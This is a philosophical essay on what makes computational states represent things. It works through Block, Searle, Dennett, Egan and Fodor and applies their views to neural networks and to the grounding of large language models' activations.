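Horst separates three things that people mean by "symbol". A marker is a conventional type such as a letter or numeral, a signifier is a marker with a meaning, and a counter is a marker with a grammatical role in some "symbol game". The string "Fad" can be an English noun, a logical formula meaning that a stands in the relation F to d, or a line on an optician's chart, where it has no grammar. An explorer who finds a tablet in an unknown script can list its characters and compare them with those of other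 scripts without knowing its grammar or meaning. So a marker needs neither grammar nor meaning, but Horst argues that markers, signifiers and counters all depend on conventions.

Horst criticizes the theory that thoughts are about things because symbols in the head have meanings, which Block calls "a kind of orthodoxy". If "symbol" has its ordinary sense, the theory is circular, because conventions depend on what people believe and intend, and these are the states whose aboutness the theory is supposed to explain. If "symbol" has some other sense, the theory's supporters must explain what it is. Horst quotes Fodor, who admits that inner representations are probably only analogous to a public language and finds it "hard to care much" whether "representation" has the same sense in both cases.

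Supporters can answer that a symbol is whatever plays a certain role in a machine. Horst says such roles are notoriously easy to find, since even the water molecules in a bucket have some functional description. He distinguishes symbols in this technical sense from symbols in the ordinary sense, and he thinks programmers succeed when they make the two correspond.

The argument about letters is convincing, but it doesn't apply to Block's gates. Block agrees that '1' is "conventionally assigned" to a voltage, but that convention concerns only what we call the state. Two inputs at 4 volts would still produce an output at 4 volts, and no other pair would, even if everyone forgot how to read numerals. Chalmers's requirement of independent parts also makes complicated roles much harder to find than Horst suggests. Horst's point about meaning still stands, since a state's role in a machine may determine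 which symbol it is without determining what it is about, and Block does not claim otherwise. In a 2011 preface, Horst emphasised that he had meant only to deny that symbols can explain why mental states have meaning, and that other notions of representation might still be useful in cognitive science.

### Moderate versions

Frances Egan, whose definition of computing addition resembles Cummins's, gives interpreters a role without agreeing that walls run WordStar. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan distinguishes two sorts of content. Mathematical content is what a mechanism's states represent when we describe it as computing a mathematical function, and Egan thinks this is essential to a computational theory. Everyday content, such as an edge or a face, is a gloss that a scientist adds to connect the mathematics with the ability the theory is supposed to explain.

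One of Egan's examples is David Marr's theory of early vision. The visual mechanism it describes takes in light intensities across the retina and computes a smoothed measure of how abruptly they change. Scientists say it detects edges because, where we live, abrupt changes in light often come from the edges of objects. In surroundings where such changes nearly always came from shadows, the same mechanism would compute the same function, but "edge" would be a bad gloss.

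This affects what counts as a mistake. In the toy network for film reviews, the middle number for "Not bad, never dull" is correct as arithmetic and wrong only as a measure of hostility. On Egan's view, whether we should describe it as a measure of hostility depends on what we want to explain. Many people will object that a rat's brain represents places whether or not a scientist finds it helpful to say so. Egan's account also has to exclude Putnam's mappings, because a rock that could count as computing any function could have any mathematical content. So Egan needs something like Block's requirement about possible inputs as much as Block does.

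Daniel Dennett gives the interpreter a different role, that of predicting what something will do. He describes three ways to do this. We can use physics, we can assume that the thing will work as designed, or we can take the "intentional stance" and treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The intentional stance is usually the only practical way to predict a chess computer. We assume that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and we work out its best move. For Dennett, having beliefs means being reliably predictable from the intentional stance.

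On Dennett's view, we still can't attribute any beliefs we like. He admits that we could credit a lectern with the belief that it is at the centre of the civilised world and a desire to stay there, but we would learn nothing new about the lectern. Taking the intentional stance towards the chess computer lets us see a pattern in its moves that we would miss if we looked only at its circuits. Dennett regards such patterns as real, although we have to take the stance to see them. When two sets of beliefs predict behaviour equally well, he thinks no further fact makes one of them correct.

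Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, concedes even more to Searle. He goes through the usual tests for what counts as a computer and finds that none excludes stomachs and washing machines. A washing machine carries information about what someone has worn recently, and its cycles follow mathematical equations. He concludes that whether something is a computer is partly a matter of perspective, but rejects Searle's claim that computational cognitive science could therefore never be a natural science. What a desktop computer's states stand for depends on its users, but this does not show that what a brain represents also depends on observers.

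Shagrir also explains why scientists take this perspective on brains but not on washing machines. They want to know how the brain performs tasks that they describe in terms of what its signals represent, such as moving a hand to a target. Explaining how a washing machine cleans clothes doesn't require saying that it represents anything. A computational explanation of the brain helps because mathematical relations among the signals correspond to mathematical relations among the things they represent. This is close to Block's explanation of the adder.

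### Why some interpretations are better than others

Block grants Searle that whether something is a computer, and which computer it is, is "in part up to us", but he denies that it is totally up to us. His example of an AND gate shows why. An engineer who found the gate without any labels could decide separately, for each of its two inputs and its output, whether 4 volts counted as '1' or as '0', which gives eight possible interpretations. The device puts out 4 volts for only one of the four possible pairs of inputs, so on any interpretation either one pair gives '1' or three pairs do. The engineer therefore has some choice about which gate this is, but can't interpret it as an exclusive-or gate, because that would need exactly two pairs to give '1'.

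Measurement allows a similar freedom. We can give a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, but once we choose a scale, the weather determines the number. Likewise, once the engineer has decided how to read the voltages, the circuit determines the answers.

Another defect of Putnam's interpretation is that no one can use the rock to find out what the automaton will do. *When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2013) defines physical computing as using a physical system to predict the result of an abstract process. The user need not be human or conscious, but there must be one. The paper adds that if every physical process were a computation, calling something a computation would tell us nothing about it. To label the rock's state s₄ as a B state, a person must already have worked out that the automaton will be in B in its fourth minute. The same goes for the clock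 and dial, because someone has to run the automaton on paper to fill in the table.

A calculator's user can learn the rules for reading its numerals first and then get answers to sums that nobody has ever done. We partly choose which numerals a calculator uses, but it is a fact about the machine that one short set of rules works for all its sums. Searle could object that being useful to a reader is still a relation to a reader. But being able to set the rules before knowing the answers matters to any user, including parts of a brain. A rat could not find food with a map that it had to relabel before every trip, because it would need to know where the food was to choose the labels. There is no agreed limit to how complicated an interpretation can be before it, rather than the system, supplies the answers, so some cases between a calculator and a rock will remain unclear.

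## Must a state be transformed in order to represent?

A calculator's circuit limits how people can interpret its states because it turns some of them into others. But many representations stay as someone left them. The strict symbol-function view, which isn't Block's, requires a state to work as a symbol. Whether this is plausible depends on what it means for a state to work as a symbol when nothing is using it.

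### Three readings

The strict view could mean any of the following:

- On the in-use reading, a state represents only while a system is transforming it.
- On the on-call reading, a state represents only if the system would transform it when a task required it.
- On the type reading, a state represents only if it belongs to a type whose members the system transforms.

Transforming a state has to include using it to produce other states. In Block's multiplier, register M holds a numeral for 3 throughout the calculation of 3 times 2. The machine adds this numeral to register A but never turns it into anything else.

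The multiplier also gives a good reason to reject the in-use reading. The machine doesn't use M while it subtracts 1 from N, so if M represented 3 only during the additions, it would stop representing 3 and start again on every cycle. But the next addition raises A by 3 because M already holds a numeral for 3.

The other two readings are harder to assess, and they give different results for different kinds of idle state:

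| | In-use reading | On-call reading | Type reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A spreadsheet that nobody opens after saving it | No | Yes, if some program could still open it | Yes |
| A memory that its owner never recalls | No | Yes, if she still could | Yes |
| A photograph in a drawer | No | Only if the system includes a person who might look at it | Doubtful, since people look at photographs but rarely compute with them |

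Block's remarks on memory fit the on-call reading. Someone who once learned that the sun is 93 million miles away may have this fact recorded in her brain, "available for causal action", though she hasn't thought about it for years. Some memories never affect behaviour. Baker and colleagues give the example of neurons in the prefrontal cortex that keep information active for a task, which the animal turns out not to need. They allow that the working-memory system still uses the information. But if maintaining a state counts as using it, almost any stored state is in use.

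The on-call and type readings disagree about a spreadsheet of bills on an old disk that no working machine can read. The on-call reading implies that the spreadsheet stopped representing the bills when the last suitable disk drive broke, although nothing on the disk changed. The type reading implies that it still represents them, because machines used to transform files of that format. The type reading seems better here, since Linear A inscriptions likewise did not stop representing things when the last person who could read them died.

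Block's remarks about mousetraps also support the type reading. He calls mousetraps a functional kind, meaning that something is a mousetrap because of what it does, whatever its materials. He adds that something can be a mousetrap because it was made to be one, even if it doesn't catch mice very well. Similarly, a file could be a set of numerals because of what files of its format are for. But this brings in the file's history, which makes the strict view more like the use-and-history view.

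The photograph of Judy is a problem for all three readings because it would still show her if someone used it as a bookmark. A supporter of the strict view can exclude the photograph by limiting the view to original content, but then the view no longer covers everything that represents.

### A machine that counts without writing anything down

Block describes a machine with three states, S₁, S₂ and S₃, that counts the '1's it receives:

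| Current state | Input | Output | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S₁ | '1' | "1" | S₂ |
| S₂ | '1' | "2" | S₃ |
| S₃ | '1' | "3" | S₁ |

When the machine receives no input, it outputs nothing and stays in the same state. If it starts in S₁ and receives five '1's, it outputs "1", "2", "3", "1", "2" and ends in S₃. It would also have ended in S₃ after two '1's, so its state doesn't show the total. It counts "modulo three", meaning that it tracks only the remainder after dividing the total by three.

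To test the correspondence condition, we can interpret S₁ as 0, S₂ as 1 and S₃ as 2. The transformation t is what the machine does when it receives a '1', and the matching operation f adds 1 and takes the remainder after division by three. For S₃, the two sides are

I(t(S₃)) = I(S₁) = 0

f(I(S₃)) = remainder of (2 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0

and the other two states also satisfy the condition. The machine relies on its state to choose the next output, and the interpretation covers every series of inputs it could receive. So it seems right to say that its states represent a count modulo three. Block doesn't say whether they do. He puts "remember" in quotation marks and points out that the machine needs no memory "of the sort that involves writing anything down".

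Block uses his counter to explain the difference between explicit and implicit memory. An ordinary computer has explicit memory because its central processor writes strings of zeros and ones in registers and reads them later. The counter has only implicit memory, which consists in the whole machine being in one state rather than another. An implicit memory can replace any finite explicit one if the machine has enough states. For example, a memory of ten two-way switches has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings, so a machine without switches would need 1,024 states to replace it. To double the capacity, an engineer would add one switch to the machine with switches but 1,024 states to the machine without them. Likewise, an engineer would have to rebuild Block's counter with another state to make it count to four.

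Block thinks that if people are computers with explicit memories, machines with only implicit memories could simulate them and have the same beliefs. He makes an exception for simulators that merely look up stored replies. The advantage of explicit symbols is that a system can combine them in new ways.

We can't tell from the table of states which kind of memory a machine has. An engineer could build the same counter from two parts that each hold a '0' or a '1', with '00' for S₁, '01' for S₂ and '10' for S₃. This version would store binary numerals. To find out whether a system has explicit symbols, we therefore have to examine its parts as well as how its overall state changes.

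According to Baker and colleagues, neuroscientists often use "explicit" differently, to mean that the brain could get at the information in one further stage of processing. The counter's state might be explicit in this sense, since it directly determines the next output, although the machine writes nothing down.

### The queen that comes out early

An unopened file is a state that has no effects. Daniel Dennett described the opposite case, in which a system behaves as if it had a certain belief but has no state with that content. The designer of a chess program complained to him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But no state in the rival program had content like "I should get my queen out early". The tendency came from many rules about other details of play.

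Dennett's example was an objection to the idea that every belief is a sentence stored in the head. Block replies by distinguishing the ordinary concept of belief from one that science could use. In the ordinary sense, most people have always believed that trees don't light up like fireflies. For scientific purposes, Block counts only explicit beliefs that can cause other things, so most people didn't have this belief until someone mentioned it. By the same standard, a human player with the program's habits doesn't believe she should get her queen out early. Her explicit strategies already explain and predict everything the extra belief would. Attributing that belief to her might even lead to a wrong prediction, because if someone pointed out the habit, she might say she had better change her strategies.

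Storing a sentence isn't enough for belief either. In another of Dennett's examples, a surgeon inserts the sentence "I have a sister in Cleveland" into a patient's brain. When the doctor asks, she says she has a sister there, but she can't give the sister's name or age, and then she remembers that she is an only child. Block accepts that she never believed it, because a belief has to fit with other beliefs well enough to survive such questions. But the inserted sentence still seems to represent her as having a sister, which is why what she says is false. A state can therefore be a representation without meeting all the requirements for belief.

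Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, suggests several ways a program could come to behave like Dennett's. It might consider its weakest pieces first and move the queen only if it finds no good move for the others. If its designers worked out the scoring for later stages of the game, few early moves will score well, and the program will keep moving the queen. Alternatively, the program might contain the instruction "If it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins says even then the program would carry out the rule without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled. The program would represent the positions of the pieces, because it stores these and can reason from them.

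Block's reply is convincing about habits that emerge from other rules, but less so about the instruction, which plainly causes the queen to come out. Cummins agrees that the instruction isn't one of the program's beliefs, but thinks that cognitive science explains behaviour mainly by the rules that systems carry out. He also describes a program that checks a circuit's capacitors only after finding that the power supply works. When the program reaches the capacitors, its current step carries the information that the power supply works, although the program has no record of this. Being at that step is like being in a state of the three-state counter, and it would be a mistake to leave it out of an explanation just because it isn't explicit.

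### Aunt Bubbles and her nephew

Sensible output doesn't show that a system transforms the relevant representations internally. To build Block's Aunt Bubbles machine, programmers would list everything a judge could type in an hour and write one suitable reply to each entry. Below each reply, they would list everything the judge could type next, and so on until the hour is up. If the judge types "Explain general relativity", the machine might find the reply "Ask my nephew, he's the professor". It then waits at that point in the list for the judge's next message.

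The machine could not exist in practice, because 30 keys can produce about 3.5 × 10²⁹ strings of just 20 characters. If it did exist, it would get from question to answer without intermediate steps that stand for parts of the problem, like a multiplier that looks up its products in a table.

The machine still represents some things. Its stored replies are English sentences, with the derived content that such sentences have. Its place in the list depends on everything the judge has typed and determines its next reply, so that place arguably represents the conversation so far. But the machine has no single state about the nephew's job on which all its replies about him depend. If he retired, Aunt Bubbles would need to learn only that one fact, while the programmers would have to find and change every reply that mentions his being a professor.

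### Lookup in language models

Some critics think that large language models work much like a huge lookup table of patterns memorised from their training text. Yetman distinguishes lookup, which retrieves the output stored for a given input, from processing based on representations. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12, but a system that represents numbers and can combine them may be able to work it out. So one test is to give a model inputs that its training did not cover.

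One of Yetman's examples is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to continue games of Othello from lists of moves, with no description of the board or the rules. At its best, 99.99% of its moves were legal. Its designers then retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the ways a game could develop. When they tested it on games from the full range, 99.98% of its moves were legal, which is very hard to explain if it was only repeating stored sequences.

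In another experiment, a language model saw sixty examples that paired colour names with numerical codes and then had to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time. When the researchers changed all the pairings but kept the relations among the colours the same, the model scored 36%. When they shuffled the pairings at random, it scored 13%. The model seems to have used the relations among the colours, though not very accurately.

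Yetman concedes that language models sometimes rely on lookup and that good performance alone never proves that a system uses a representation. A driver who reaches a school by an unfamiliar route may have used a map, or she may have a habit of turning right that happens to lead there.

A looser kind of lookup can also handle new inputs. A translation program might group words by the pairs of letters they contain. The unfamiliar word "kitty" shares more pairs with "kitten" than with "cat", so the program would translate it as "chaton". Yetman replies that the groups are learned representations of the words' features. This is reasonable, but it blurs the contrast with lookup. The Aunt Bubbles machine's place in its list carries information about what the judge typed, and the machine uses this information to choose its replies whatever she types. It seems to meet all of Yetman's conditions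 for representing the conversation. The important difference may therefore be whether a system has states that it can use for many purposes, rather than whether it has any representations.

### Weights, activations and idle numbers

A trained network's weights contain no list of statements that anyone could read. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) distinguishes three ways a system might be said to know a rule. It may have explicit knowledge, as when a program looks up "Paris is the capital of France" in a database. It may merely conform to the rule, which means only that its outputs fit. A network that tells cats from dogs might conform equally well to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils. Tacit knowledge, a notion Budding takes from the philosopher Martin Davies, lies between these two. A system with tacit knowledge has no explicit statement of the rule, but some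 structure inside it corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour.

Davies denied that neural networks can have tacit knowledge. Budding argues that language models can, but describes the evidence so far as preliminary. That evidence includes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's stored association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris so that its outputs placed the tower in Berlin. The model then also produced text in which people pass the Brandenburg Gate on their way to the tower. A table like Aunt Bubbles's would have needed a separate change for each answer. The result suggests that many outputs depended on one stored structure, as they would if the model had learned a single fact.

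This structure does nothing until someone asks about the tower, so it represents the tower's location on the on-call reading but not on the in-use reading. A model that nobody runs has the same status as an unopened spreadsheet. The network is also distinct from the computer that runs it. Cummins notes that a chess program's file on a disk represents the program's rules to the software that reads the file, not to the chess system. Similarly, the computer reads a network's weights as numerals, but no layer of the network reads them as statements about Paris.

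Activations are less like stored files, because a network computes them for one input and normally passes them straight on to the next layer. This doesn't guarantee that every number in an activation has an effect. Suppose the toy network for film reviews has a second layer that produces a single hostility score. Its weights for the three numbers of the activation are −1, 3 and 0, and like the first layer, it replaces a negative total with zero:

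| Favourable and unfavourable words | Activation | Total | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 1 | (2, 0, 3) | −2 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | (0, 1, 2) | 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | (1, 2, 6.5) | 5 | 5 |

In the top row, the 2 at the start of the activation makes no difference, since changing it to 0 would leave the score at 0. But the same position matters in the bottom row, where changing the 1 to 0 would raise the score to 6. The 2 in the top row is like a memory that a person could recall but happens not to need.

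The last number in each activation has a weight of 0, so it can't affect the score for any review. It still carries information about the words in the review that a researcher could read out, so it counts as a representation on the information view. It doesn't count on the on-call reading, because no input could make the network use it. Experiments that change activations can reveal such unused numbers. But an engineer could replace the second layer with one that uses the last number, so whether it is "on call" depends on whether we mean the network as it is or as someone might rebuild it.

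Some activations may be like the states of Block's counter, which represent a count rather than anything in the latest input alone. In a 2024 forum post, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, the AI researcher Lewis Smith gives the example of a variable that keeps count while a program repeats a procedure. Such a variable is hard to interpret from the program's inputs and outputs, and Smith thinks we can really understand it only by understanding the program. In the comments, Smith compares several ways to rank chess moves. A program that applies an explicit rule to the position represents the rule's results explicitly, while one that searches through many moves in parallel may represent them only tacitly. Smith doesn't know which of these a neural network resembles more, and doubts that it must be "secretly" explicit.

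## What fixes the content of a state

Block's three-state counter counts modulo three if S₁ stands for 0, S₂ for 1 and S₃ for 2. But S₂ could instead stand for 2 and S₃ for 1. Each '1' input would then take the machine from 0 to 2, from 2 to 1 or from 1 to 0, so it would count down instead of up. Both interpretations meet the correspondence condition, and the machine works the same way under both. An orderly system of transformations therefore does not always determine what its states represent.

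### One circuit, two sums

The labels in the adder are just as easy to swap, so that 4 volts counts as '0' and 7 volts as '1'. Block mentions that this turns the AND gate into an inclusive-or gate, but he doesn't follow the swap through the rest of the circuit. His description of the gates is enough to calculate the result. The EXCLUSIVE-OR gate puts out 4 volts when its inputs differ, so with the new labels it outputs '0' when they differ and '1' when they are the same. The adder now computes a + b + 1:

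| Input voltages | Output voltages | With 4 volts as '1' | With 4 volts as '0' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7, 7 | 7, 7 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| 7, 4 | 7, 4 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |
| 4, 7 | 7, 4 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 4, 4 | 4, 7 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |

The formula holds because the swap turns each digit d into 1 − d. If the inputs are a and b under the new labels, they were 1 − a and 1 − b under the old ones, and the old answer was their sum, 2 − a − b. Swapping both digits of a two-digit binary numeral turns the number n into 3 − n, so the new answer is 3 − (2 − a − b) = a + b + 1.

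Both readings differ from interpreting Searle's wall as running WordStar. Each covers all four possible pairs of inputs, and someone could learn either one in advance and use the circuit to find answers she didn't know.

Insisting that the operation be addition would exclude the new labels, but not another reinterpretation that Block describes, on which '1' denotes 2, '2' denotes 4, '3' denotes 6, and so on. A machine that turns '3' and '4' into '7' is still adding, because 6 + 8 = 14. Multiplication does have to change, because a multiplier turns '3' and '4' into '12', which now denotes 24, but 6 × 8 is 48. Block says only that the operations need nonstandard versions too. The nonstandard version of multiplication is xy/2, because if the inputs denote x = 2a and y = 2b, the output denotes 2ab.

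The steps between input and output don't help here, although they distinguished Block's two multipliers. When the register machine multiplies '3' by '2', register M now denotes 6 and register N denotes 4. On each cycle the machine takes 2 from N and adds 6 to A, so A goes from 0 to 6 to 12. This is the right answer because 6 × 4 ÷ 2 = 12.

The machine's changes of state are the same whether we read its symbols as the original numbers or the doubled ones, so they can't show which reading is right. Saying that the machine is multiplying already assumes the first reading. In the equation I(t(s)) = f(I(s)), the machine determines the transformation t, but we can choose any interpretation I that gives different symbols different contents, and then define f as whatever operation makes the two sides equal. The equation rules out some combinations of I and f, but something else has to determine which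 of the remaining ones is correct.

Oron Shagrir has since argued that one physical system can carry out several computations at once, and that the contents of its states settle which of them explains what it does. Mark Sprevak has argued that we need contents to say which function a device computes, using the example of a gate that could be AND or OR. Nir Fresco, Jack Copeland and Marty Wolf call this phenomenon the indeterminacy of computation and advise caution about claims that a group of neurons computes one particular function.

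If Shagrir and Sprevak are right, explaining the contents of a system's states by the function it computes would be circular. One could avoid the circularity by saying that the gate computes only what both sets of labels have in common, which is that two 4-volt inputs produce 4 volts and any other pair produces 7. But a circuit described only in this way doesn't count as adding numbers.

### Links to the world outside

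Block replies to the problem of the even numbers that a symbol's function includes its links to perception and action. People say "two cats" when they see a pair of cats, but not when they see one or five. Thoughts that involve the symbol '3' also affect people's actions towards three things in ways that they don't affect actions towards eight. These links would be hard to explain if '3' denoted 6.

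A pet feeder could give the adder links of this sort. The feeder has two pads, each of which puts out 4 volts when a cat sits on it and 7 volts when it is empty. The adder receives these voltages, and its two output voltages control how many bowls of food come out: none for 7 and 7, one for 7 and 4, and two for 4 and 7. If 4 volts is '1', the inputs represent the number of cats and the output represents the number of bowls, so it is easy to see why two cats get two bowls. If 4 volts is '0', the inputs represent the number of empty pads, and the output represents one more than that number. This second reading is not false, but it is a roundabout way to explain how the cats get fed.

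Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, had drawn the boundary in a different place. He defended a two-factor version of functional role semantics, which he called conceptual role semantics. One factor is a symbol's causal role in a person's reasoning and decisions. For example, a symbol '→' in someone's head means "if … then" partly because of the inferences she draws with it. If she accepts 'Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal' and 'Felix is a cat', she tends to conclude that Felix is an animal. If she accepts the same conditional and 'Felix is not an animal', she tends to conclude that Felix is not a cat. Block says these roles "stop at the skin". The other factor is what the symbols refer to in the world, which he leaves to a separate theory of reference.

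Block needs the second factor because of Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment. Twin Earth is a planet just like ours, except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a different substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Block imagines standing beside a swimming pool with his trousers on fire. His duplicate on Twin Earth is in the same situation. Both think "Water puts out fires", and both jump in. The symbols in their heads have the same role, which explains why they do the same thing. But one is thinking about H₂O and the other about XYZ, so the symbols' role inside the head doesn't determine what the thought is about.

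Gilbert Harman, whose work Block cites for the reply about cats, preferred a single-factor version, in which a concept's role extends into the world. For example, part of what makes something the concept of red is its involvement in seeing red things. Block objected in 1986 that once such roles covered everything a theory of reference has to cover, the single-factor and two-factor versions might differ only in wording. He doesn't choose between them in the later chapter. On either version, whether '1' denotes 1 or 2 depends on something outside the system that uses the symbol.

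The division also answers an objection that Jerry Fodor made to a similar theory. Fodor imagined someone claiming that the question "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" means "Find out whether the sentence 'Napoleon won at Waterloo' occurs in a certain library book." But then the question would be about a sentence, not Napoleon. Block replies that the objection succeeds only against a theory in which internal procedures determine what language is about, and in his theory the other factor determines that.

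The internal factor has its own difficulties. If one person would infer "dangerous" from "tiger" and another wouldn't, it is unclear whether "tiger" has the same role for both. Block suspects that a science of meaning should replace "same" and "different" with degrees of similarity, and he admits that his proposal is closer to a framework than a finished theory.

### The cow in the dark

The factor outside the skin also needs a theory. The information view, an obvious candidate, has trouble explaining mistakes. Suppose a state in someone's brain, H, usually occurs when she sees a horse, but on a dark night a cow sets it off. We want to say that she has mistaken a cow for a horse. But if horses cause 95 of 100 occurrences of H and cows at night cause the other 5, H is more closely correlated with "horse or cow at night" than with "horse". If a state represents what it is most closely correlated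 with, H represents "horse or cow at night", and she made no mistake.

This is the disjunction problem ("disjunction" is the logician's word for "or"). Fodor raised it against the theories of Fred Dretske and Dennis Stampe, and Block thinks it refutes them. The pet feeder has the same problem. If someone leaves a bag of flour on one pad, a bowl of food comes out, and it isn't obvious whether the circuit has miscounted cats or correctly counted heavy things.

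We can't define what a sentence represents as whatever is usually the case when people assert it, because people assert some sentences falsely more often than truly. Block's example is famous last words. We also can't count only the occasions when the sentence is true, because the theory was supposed to explain what makes it true.

Fodor's own suggestion, as Block presents it in both works, was to look at ideal conditions. If M is a sentence in someone's head and T is a state of affairs, then T is what M represents if and only if

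in ideal conditions, M is in the Belief Box when and only when T is the case.

In good light and close up, a cow would not make anyone believe that a horse was there. When someone sees a cow at night and believes it is a horse, her belief still represents a horse, and it is false because the conditions are poor.

This account works well for beliefs about horses, but Block objects that it doesn't work for theoretical beliefs. A person could have excellent eyesight and all the evidence and still not believe that space is curved or that some quarks have charm, because nobody had thought of the right theory. Adding that people in ideal conditions have the right theory would make the account circular, because the right theory is the true one. Imagining special senses that detect quarks doesn't help either, and Block compares it to explaining what a sentence represents by saying when an all-knowing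 wizard would believe it.

Another of Block's objections concerns properties that always go together. By a law of physics, a metal's electrical and thermal conductivity are correlated. If a person in ideal conditions believed that the electrical conductivity was rising exactly when it was, they would also hold that belief exactly when the thermal conductivity was rising. Fodor's account therefore gives the same content to the belief that electrical conductivity is rising and the belief that thermal conductivity is rising. Block suggests adding something like conceptual role, since people draw different conclusions from the two beliefs. This is a good argument for having two factors, since conceptual role helps to distinguish properties that always go together and links with the world help to exclude the doubled numbers.

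Fodor later answered the disjunction problem differently, arguing that cows set off H only because horses do, while horses would set it off even if cows never did. The use-and-history view appeals instead to what selection or learning favoured, but that history can fit more than one content, as it did with the bacterium's magnets.

### Meaning and the Chinese Room

All these theories assume that symbols can get their meanings from a combination of what they do and how they are connected to the world. Searle denies that symbol processing could ever be enough for understanding. In his Chinese Room thought experiment, an English speaker sits in a room and receives slips of paper with Chinese writing on them. He looks up the marks in a library of instructions and passes out sensible replies. The instructions describe the symbol processing in the head of a real Chinese speaker, yet the man doesn't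 understand Chinese.

Block defends what Searle called the systems reply. He argues that the man in Searle's Chinese room is only one part of the system, like the central processor in a computer, and that what is true of a part needn't be true of the whole. For example, Bill's company may have sold uranium to North Korea even though Bill never has. Searle answered that the man could memorise the whole library and do everything in his head. Block replies that the man would then be carrying out the thoughts of a Chinese-speaking system without being aware of them.

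Block is right that this argument against meaning has a gap, but the gap doesn't show where meaning comes from. He accepts that people will credit the larger system with thoughts only if they already find the symbol-processing theory plausible. On his own account of numerals, it also matters what the system is connected to. A room that only exchanges slips of paper has no perceptual contact with things like a pair of cats. Its symbols might still get their contents from the Chinese speaker whose program it runs, but then the processing alone would not supply them.

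### Is a "Paris" activation about a city or a word?

A language model trained only on text is in a similar position. When it processes the word "Paris", its activations differ from those for other words. They might be about the city, or only about the word "Paris" and the words that often occur near it. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how these activations, which are vectors (lists of numbers), could be about anything beyond text.

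They adapt the question from Stevan Harnad, who compared symbolic AI programs to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more Chinese. To make a similar point about language models, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a superintelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns the statistical patterns in two castaways' messages, then cuts the cable and answers in their place. It may use the word "coconut" in the right places even though it has never encountered a coconut.

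People often say that such a system lacks "grounding", but Coelho Mollo and Millière find five different uses of this word:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation to |
| --- | --- |
| Referential | The thing in the world that it is about |
| Sensorimotor | Representations used in sensing and moving |
| Relational | Other words or representations |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation takes it to mean |
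| Epistemic | A store of facts |

They argue that only referential grounding answers the question, because the other kinds of grounding connect representations only to further representations. Relations among words are not enough, since indefinitely many networks of representations could be coherent, and something has to determine which one fits our world. This is much the same problem as the one about even numbers.

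Sensory data is not enough to fix content either. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a neural network that learns to predict how the recordings continue. The network would connect its word for a football with the sight of a pitch and the movement of a kick, but it would have access only to records of these things, much as a language model has access only to text. This doesn't undermine Block's appeal to perception, because he relied on the connection between a numeral and actual pairs of cats. A recording helps only if it preserves some connection of that kind.

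Coelho Mollo and Millière set out two conditions for referential grounding, drawing on theories like those of Millikan and Shea:

- The state must carry information about the thing because of some causal connection with it, and the system must make use of this information.
- Selection or learning must have given the state the function of carrying this information.

Their example is a kind of neuron in the visual system that evolution favoured because it tends to fire when an edge is in view.

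A "Paris" activation has a good chance of meeting the first condition. People who knew something about the city wrote about it, and their texts shaped the model's weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a 2021 study in which Liétard and colleagues predicted cities' coordinates from language models' internal representations with better than chance accuracy. So the activations carry some information about where the cities are, although it came through what people had written.

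The second condition is harder to meet. A language model's basic training rewards it for predicting the next word of a text, whether or not the text is true. If every document in its training data put Paris on the coast, the model would predict best by putting it there too. This suggests that the activation's function is to track what people write about Paris, not Paris itself.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think the best candidates for grounding are models trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge a model's answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. If the judges prefer true answers, this could provide the missing history. Training would favour an activation partly because it led to correct answers about Paris, and an answer that put Paris on the coast would be a mistake. But judges can also reward an answer because it sounds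 convincing, and then the activation's function might be only to produce what judges like to read. Its function depends on what the judges rewarded, so the general argument can't settle the matter for every model.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that Coelho Mollo and Millière allow for some grounding in limited domains even without human feedback. It also asks what referential grounding achieves, since they do not offer it as evidence that a model understands language. Models might well be just as successful without it, if relations among words are enough to produce good answers. But grounding would still affect how we should describe a failure, because an activation about Paris can misrepresent the city, while one that is only about texts may represent them accurately even when the texts are wrong.

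Other philosophers think that the words a model produces can refer to the city without any of this. Rhee (2026) describes two arguments for this view in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen point out that the words in a model's training data have a history of people using them to refer to things. Koch argues that a model can inherit a name's reference through this history, as people do when they talk about Napoleon without having met him.

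Block says in a footnote that the symbol for Aristotle in a person's head gets its reference from the public name "Aristotle", which refers to Aristotle because of a chain of speakers that goes back to him. If so, a model's "Paris" activation can't be ruled out as a representation of the city just because it is connected to the city through other people's words. The model's printed word "Paris" refers to the city, but that doesn't show that any activation inside the model does. A similar chain might connect a parrot's "Paris" to the city, but few people would infer that something in the parrot's brain represents Paris.

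Rhee accepts that models may have a limited form of reference, but objects that Coelho Mollo and Millière make reference too simple. They describe it loosely as a representation's "hooking onto" something in the world. Rhee thinks this suggests a single link from a word to a thing, when referring to Paris also involves distinguishing Paris, France, from Paris, Texas, accepting corrections, and continuing to refer to the same city throughout a conversation. This is a fair description of how people use names, but it doesn't show that the two conditions are wrong. Block's two-factor theory already allows for both a symbol's reference and its role in thinking.

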